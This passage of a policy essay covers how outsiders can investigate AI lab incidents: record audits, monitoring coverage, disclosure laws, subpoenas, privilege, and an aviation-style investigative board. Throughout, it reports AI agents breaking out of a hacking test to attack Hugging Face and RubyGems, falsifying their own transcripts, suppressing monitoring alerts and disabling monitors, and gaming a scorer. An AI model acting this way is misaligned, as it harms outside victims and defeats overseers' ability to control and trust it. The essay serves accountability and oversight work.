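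Rejected proposals are the most sensitive record and the easiest to misread, because one refusal, like one warning, means little unless an investigator also sees the other proposals managers considered that quarter. The estimates attached to them would still be valuable. A memo from May estimating that monitoring hacking tests would take two engineers a month would be much better evidence of the burden than a figure the company worked out after the breach, when it had reason to make the precaution look burdensome.

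### Whether the records are complete

An investigator who receives records from a company also has to find out what is missing. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search mostly finds what the company already knows about. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from the relevant week that mentioned the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

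The same approach would work for an inventory of safeguards. An investigator could draw 100 runs at random from a lab's computing records for June, rather than from the monitoring team's own list, and check whether a monitor had reviewed each one. If all 100 had been reviewed, the investigator could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that monitoring covered at least about 97 per cent of June's runs. To check the alert log, the investigator would start from the monitoring tools' raw output and see whether each alert led to a recorded decision.

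Outsiders have already made one measurement of this kind. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system was set up to cover only 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July. So outsiders can establish what a lab's protections were like at an earlier date if they arrive soon enough.

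OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to reveal independently anything OpenAI redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. A short return visit to test the patches would have made that statement far more useful to readers.

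Some outside evidence about Anthropic predates most of its incidents. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise covered internal agents, so it reveals little about tests at Irregular. But the report came out before the July disclosures, so hindsight about them could not have shaped it.

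Labs could also make it possible to check that their own records have not been altered. Each month a lab would calculate a *hash* of every relevant file, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The lab would deposit the codes with an outside organisation and keep the files. After an incident, an investigator would recalculate the codes from the files the lab handed over and compare them with the deposited ones. A match would show that the lab had not changed the file since the deposit.

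This would cost very little and disclose almost nothing. It would not prove that a file was accurate when staff wrote it. A lab could still withhold an embarrassing file unless it had to deposit a numbered list of all files in each category, so that outsiders could see if one was missing. The files would also be useful to a panel that reviews them without knowing the outcome.

Investigators also need precise times for individual actions. The transcripts that METR and Redwood received had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough for a history of the attack, but they might be too rough to judge whether staff could have stopped the agents in the 26 minutes between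 the first theft of data and the posting of credentials.

### Objections to disclosure

A full public inventory of safeguards would show attackers what work a lab does not monitor, and a table of missed incidents would show them which tricks succeed. Models could use the information too. According to METR, the agents in July relied on the published ExploitGym paper to guess how the scorer would judge them. These risks are a strong reason to keep the details of current monitors confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the dates and coverage of monitors that a lab has already replaced, unless the new versions share their weaknesses.

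Companies also want to protect trade secrets. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces Sam McCandlish's defence of the November redactions. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted evidence was commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was studying.

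That argument is reasonable for a study of what makes AI research faster, because the evidence is largely the secret itself. But a rival would learn little about training a model from most of the records in the table, such as the time of an alert, the name of the team that received it or the reasons for letting a run continue. Costs could reveal the scale of a lab's computing, but a lab can give them as percentages, as OpenAI did for its new monitoring.

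Naming an organisation that the agents broke into could invite further attacks or alarm its customers, and the organisation never agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI still has not named one of the services its agents used, and METR left some search terms out of its report because they mentioned companies that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. Investigators can replace names with labels in public and contact the organisations privately. They should contact them even if the names are already public, because a victim's logs are one of the few sources that the lab does not control. METR, for instance, was able to compare its transcripts with Hugging Face's account, and both indicated that the agents lost access on 13 July.

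Confidential access resolves much of this, although companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to competitors. In OpenAI's monitoring pilot, staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. The METR team working with Anthropic is bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material.

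Confidentiality means that the public has to trust the investigators. A public summary reduces the need for trust only if its statements are specific enough to be proved wrong. Readers learn almost nothing from "The company has strengthened its monitoring." A useful summary would give the share of hacking tests that a monitor covered on 7 July, the number of serious alerts in the previous six months, how many of those alerts led staff to stop a run, and which questions the investigators could not answer. This information would not help an attacker much, and a later investigator could check all of it.

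Outside investigations also take time from the people repairing the damage. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions during what METR calls an unusually busy period. Good records would reduce that burden, which is another reason for labs to start keeping them before an incident. METR also fears discouraging future invitations. Labs could partly address this by agreeing in advance to the scope and publication rights of any investigation. That would make it harder for a lab to punish a critical report by offering worse terms the next time, though a voluntary agreement can always lapse.

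### Employees as a source

Some of the most important evidence about earlier care has come from inside the companies without their approval. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about monitoring, and outsiders know this only because The New York Times saw their emails. None of the questions in the METR and Redwood investigation would have revealed those emails.

Early in October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak believed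 the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni reported being faulted for talking too much to outside safety organisations, took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

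OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter had covered, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company did not say what the further breach was, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The research leaders also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it signed four such contracts the following month.

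Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If they broke a clear rule, the company has a legitimate interest in enforcing it, since it could hardly give outsiders deep access to its systems otherwise. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose their job, and never learns which message was the problem, may decide to tell the next investigator as little as possible.

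It would help both sides if a lab stated in writing, before an investigation begins, which records and subjects its staff may discuss with investigators and who decides doubtful cases. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV. An on-call engineer might explain the decision of 27 June more candidly without a manager in the room, but would still need to know beforehand that answering was allowed.

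## What the law makes labs disclose, and what it discourages them from disclosing

Outsiders examined the July incidents on terms that the labs accepted. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, and American officials can demand internal records from a company they are investigating. But the threat of lawsuits gives a company reason to write down and publish as little as possible.

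### What developers have to report

The three main regimes require developers to report incidents and to have a safety framework, a document that sets out how they manage severe risks.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
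| Deadline for reporting | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Frameworks; yearly summary of incidents | Frameworks; yearly report | Summaries of frameworks in some cases |
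| Incidents in internal testing | Reportable if they meet the definition | Same | Uncertain for models never sold in the EU |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" exactly as California does. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it causes death or bodily injury
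- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring disclosure. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research have since found that some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. The exception for evaluations probably does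 not exempt OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to elicit deception.

The hardest requirement for the breach to meet would be increased catastrophic risk. In Arnold and Llerena's view, an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties. Someone could reply that hundreds of agents attacking a company together should raise the estimate of that risk. But the developer makes this judgment first and has little to gain from deciding that its own model has become more dangerous.

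Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and METR and Redwood's findings made much of the evidence of deception public. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

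Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. Claude reached the internet through a connection that Anthropic and Irregular had left open, so it did not have to deceive anyone. The deadline runs from discovery. If Anthropic's January break-in had been reportable, the 15 days would have started in August, when Anthropic discovered it. Under the same rule, a lab that never searched its records would not have had to report such a break-in at all.

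### What a state report would reveal about earlier safeguards

Even a report on a qualifying incident would contain very little information. According to the Institute for Law & AI's recommendations for amending SB 53, which appear alongside the institute's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the developer only has to date the incident, describe it briefly, and say why the law covers it and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model. The developer does not have to say which protections were running. OpenAI's blog post of 21 July contained more than the law requires, and OpenAI published it well before any 15-day deadline.

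SB 53's other duties are more useful for judging earlier care. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about how it does so. A dated framework is evidence of what the lab had promised before an incident. But the lab could promise little and still comply, because according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

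Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public does not see these summaries. The law firm O'Melveny puts the penalty for breaking the Act at up to $1 million per violation. A summary sent in the spring of 2026 might show whether OpenAI had considered that agents could escape from a test. But the institute points out that developers send only the assessments they choose to make, so a lab can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

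California may change some of this, because Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach. The institute suggests basing the definition on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. It also suggests requiring developers to report near misses and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

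### The European rules

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The institute explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models inside them. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face incident, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, would not have required a report.

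The Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be taking a risk by ignoring its reading.

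OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. The institute argues that the most natural reason it had to report was GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement, because the Act covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI released Sol publicly on 9 July, one day after agents reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the rules, the report would have had to cover the prototype too.

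The Act might not cover incidents involving only unreleased models at all, such as one in which an internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's application. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the institute, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, perhaps partly because it is unclear what the law covers.

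The European rules come closest to producing evidence of earlier safeguards. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their frameworks and, for each model they release, a report describing the protections they use. In an incident report, they must analyse the root cause, including any failure of those protections, and they must keep their records of the incident for at least five years. Since August the AI Office has also been able to demand further documents and fine developers.

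For the Hugging Face breach, these documents might show what OpenAI had told a regulator before July about its sandboxes and monitors. They might not show whether a monitor was watching a particular hacking test, or why on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June. The AI Office keeps most of what it receives confidential, so outsiders may never learn what it concluded.

### Officials who can demand records

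Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told the company to preserve its records, including safety policies for evaluations and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards, and warned of court sanctions if it did not. They also asked OpenAI to stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

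Alabama then turned the request into an order. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued by the state Attorney General's Office and dated 20 August, makes 16 requests, several of which directly concern earlier care. OpenAI must describe every safety measure it used in the tests that led to the breach, identify every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and produce the documents about those concerns. It must hand over drafts as well as final versions, and say who destroyed any missing document, when and why. Someone at the company must swear that the response is complete.

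These requests would probably cover the two employees' emails about monitoring and any written reasons for the decision of 27 June. They are less suited to finding a gap in monitoring, because they concern the safety of evaluations, not the monitors OpenAI was running on its coding agents and training runs. An investigator needs information about both to see what the company left unmonitored.

The response was due on 14 September, and neither side appears to have published it. Alabama had announced a conclusion before it could have read the documents. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the subject of the investigation as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

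California has gone furthest. It opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

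OpenAI disputes this account. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

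The lawsuit gives California more power to obtain evidence than the investigation did. The state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can decide whether the company may withhold a document. This may be the best chance of learning why staff let the 27 June run continue. But if the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent them formal demands in mid-October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it wants documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the FTC inquiry the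 first official American enforcement action over rogue AI agents. The FTC has announced no findings.

Alabama, California and the FTC are all relying at least partly on laws against misleading the public. These laws can indirectly bring out evidence about earlier safeguards, because an official who wants to prove that a company misdescribed its protections has to establish what they were. But a lab that made no promises about its safeguards is harder to accuse, however weak they were.

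None of the three main federal proposals is law yet. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to let outsiders see safeguards before an incident because, according to the publication Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### The price of candour

Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, and most also admit its investigation reports, even when they exclude evidence of the repairs that followed. OpenAI's publications have already been used against it. Alabama's subpoena uses the company's first blog post to define the incident and bases document requests on sentences from it. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

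OpenAI also told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A lab that had searched less thoroughly, or counted only serious cases, would have reported a smaller number for Bonta to cite.

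Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has also sued the company, alleging that it knew its agents were out of control before the attack. More suits may follow. The institute also sees a plausible argument for applying the main federal law against hacking, although courts would have to settle hard questions about intent. Where liability depends on intent, a memo recording what staff knew increases the legal risk to the company that wrote it.

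Companies can protect some of this material from disclosure. *Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* covers material that lawyers, or experts working for them, prepare because they expect a lawsuit. OpenAI says it hired outside experts to assist its lawyers, so it may try to withhold the experts' findings.

Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that a company may keep confidential what an employee told its lawyer, but the employee must still answer questions about what happened. An alert from June does not become privileged because someone forwards it to a lawyer in August, though the experts' opinion of how staff handled the alert might be privileged. If somebody recorded the facts, the main risk from privilege is that outsiders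 won't see the experts' diagnosis.

Hiring experts through lawyers does not always keep their reports confidential. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant. The bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2015, a court protected most of an investigation that the retailer Target had run for its lawyers after its own breach. Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes.

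These decisions give a company a legal reason to keep its most thorough analysis from the engineers who could use it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could read the conclusions. A lab that followed such advice might protect itself in court but repeat the mistake that led to the incident.

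### Whether the law should protect investigations

People who favour protection can argue that candid investigations help others. If an engineer at OpenAI writes that the company ignored three warnings because a release was due, other labs can learn from it before they make the same mistake. The engineer's opinion is much less useful to a plaintiff, who can prove the three warnings from the original records. Protecting the opinion would therefore weaken victims' cases only a little and might prevent a great deal of harm. It would also reduce an unfairness that Arnold and Llerena describe, in which companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

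The best argument against protection is that the company holds evidence outsiders can't get. A victim such as Hugging Face can see what happened to its own servers but not what OpenAI's staff discussed in June. The company's investigators can interview everyone while memories are fresh, and nobody can repeat those interviews two years later. If the law protects their report, the company will have an incentive to keep as much as possible in the report and out of other records. The public would lose access to that information without good evidence that companies investigate less when courts can read the results.

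OpenAI's conduct partly supports each side. Fear of lawsuits did not stop it from publishing a detailed timeline, but the timeline gives few of the reasons for its staff's decisions, the information a plaintiff would most want. The best compromise would protect a company's analysis only if the company discloses the facts, including records of alerts, decisions and safeguards. American aviation has worked roughly this way for decades.

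### The aviation model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Its investigators can enter the site, take wreckage for testing, and compel people to testify and hand over records. The board determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order changes. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have those powers. The FAA may reject a recommendation but must respond to it.

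Companies take part through the *party system*. The board invites organisations with relevant expertise, typically the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, to supply technical specialists who work under its direction. It excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing victims. Parties may propose conclusions, but the board writes its own. In 2024, Boeing gave reporters unpublished information about the investigation of a door panel that had blown off a 737 MAX. The board responded by cutting off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

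Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. The board's rules apply this to its final report, which contains its analysis and its view of the cause, so a plaintiff has to prove fault without relying on either. Investigators' factual reports remain usable, and the board publishes most of them with supporting documents in a public file. Investigators may also testify about the facts they observed, but may not give opinions.

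The bar applies only to suits for damages. California is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, so a copy of the aviation rule would probably not have kept a board's conclusions out of that case.

Several of these features would suit AI incidents well. A board with its own powers could investigate without an invitation, choose its own questions, and examine a developer, a supplier such as Irregular and a victim together. It could also look beyond the technical fault, as the board did in the door panel case when it blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. An equivalent finding about OpenAI would have to cover how warnings were passed between its teams, which METR and Redwood's terms excluded. Separating facts from analysis would also work, since alerts, dates and lists of running monitors are easy to distinguish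 from opinions about who should have acted.

The party system would transfer less easily. *Safety in the Skies*, RAND's review of the board in the late 1990s, warned that the companies helping it are often the ones victims will sue. The problem would be worse in AI, because a handful of labs employ many of the people who understand these models. A board could borrow specialists from competing labs, but those labs could learn trade secrets from the lab under investigation, and they have similar incidents of their own. The board would need a permanent technical staff, or outside researchers not chosen by the lab it is investigating.

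A plane crash is also hard to miss, whereas Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in. An AI board would have nothing to investigate unless labs had a duty to look for incidents and report them. It would also have to work faster than the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation. In that time, a lab may have replaced the model, the monitor and the test. OpenAI had already deactivated its research prototype when METR and Redwood arrived in the summer.

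The institute suggests another idea from aviation, a *safe harbour* from sanctions for those who file reports. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they have reported. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. It works partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few leading AI labs, so removing the name from a report would seldom hide who sent it. AI companies would therefore need a legal promise about how officials may use their reports. The EU's Code of Practice makes a weaker promise, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

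Finally, airliners must carry flight recorders, so investigators usually have data and cockpit recordings that the crew could not choose to leave out. AI labs keep transcripts of what their agents do, but neither California nor New York requires them to record which safeguards were running or why staff let a test continue. The door panel investigators had the same problem. Nobody at Boeing had recorded the work in which employees removed the panel and put it back without its bolts, so there was no document to subpoena.
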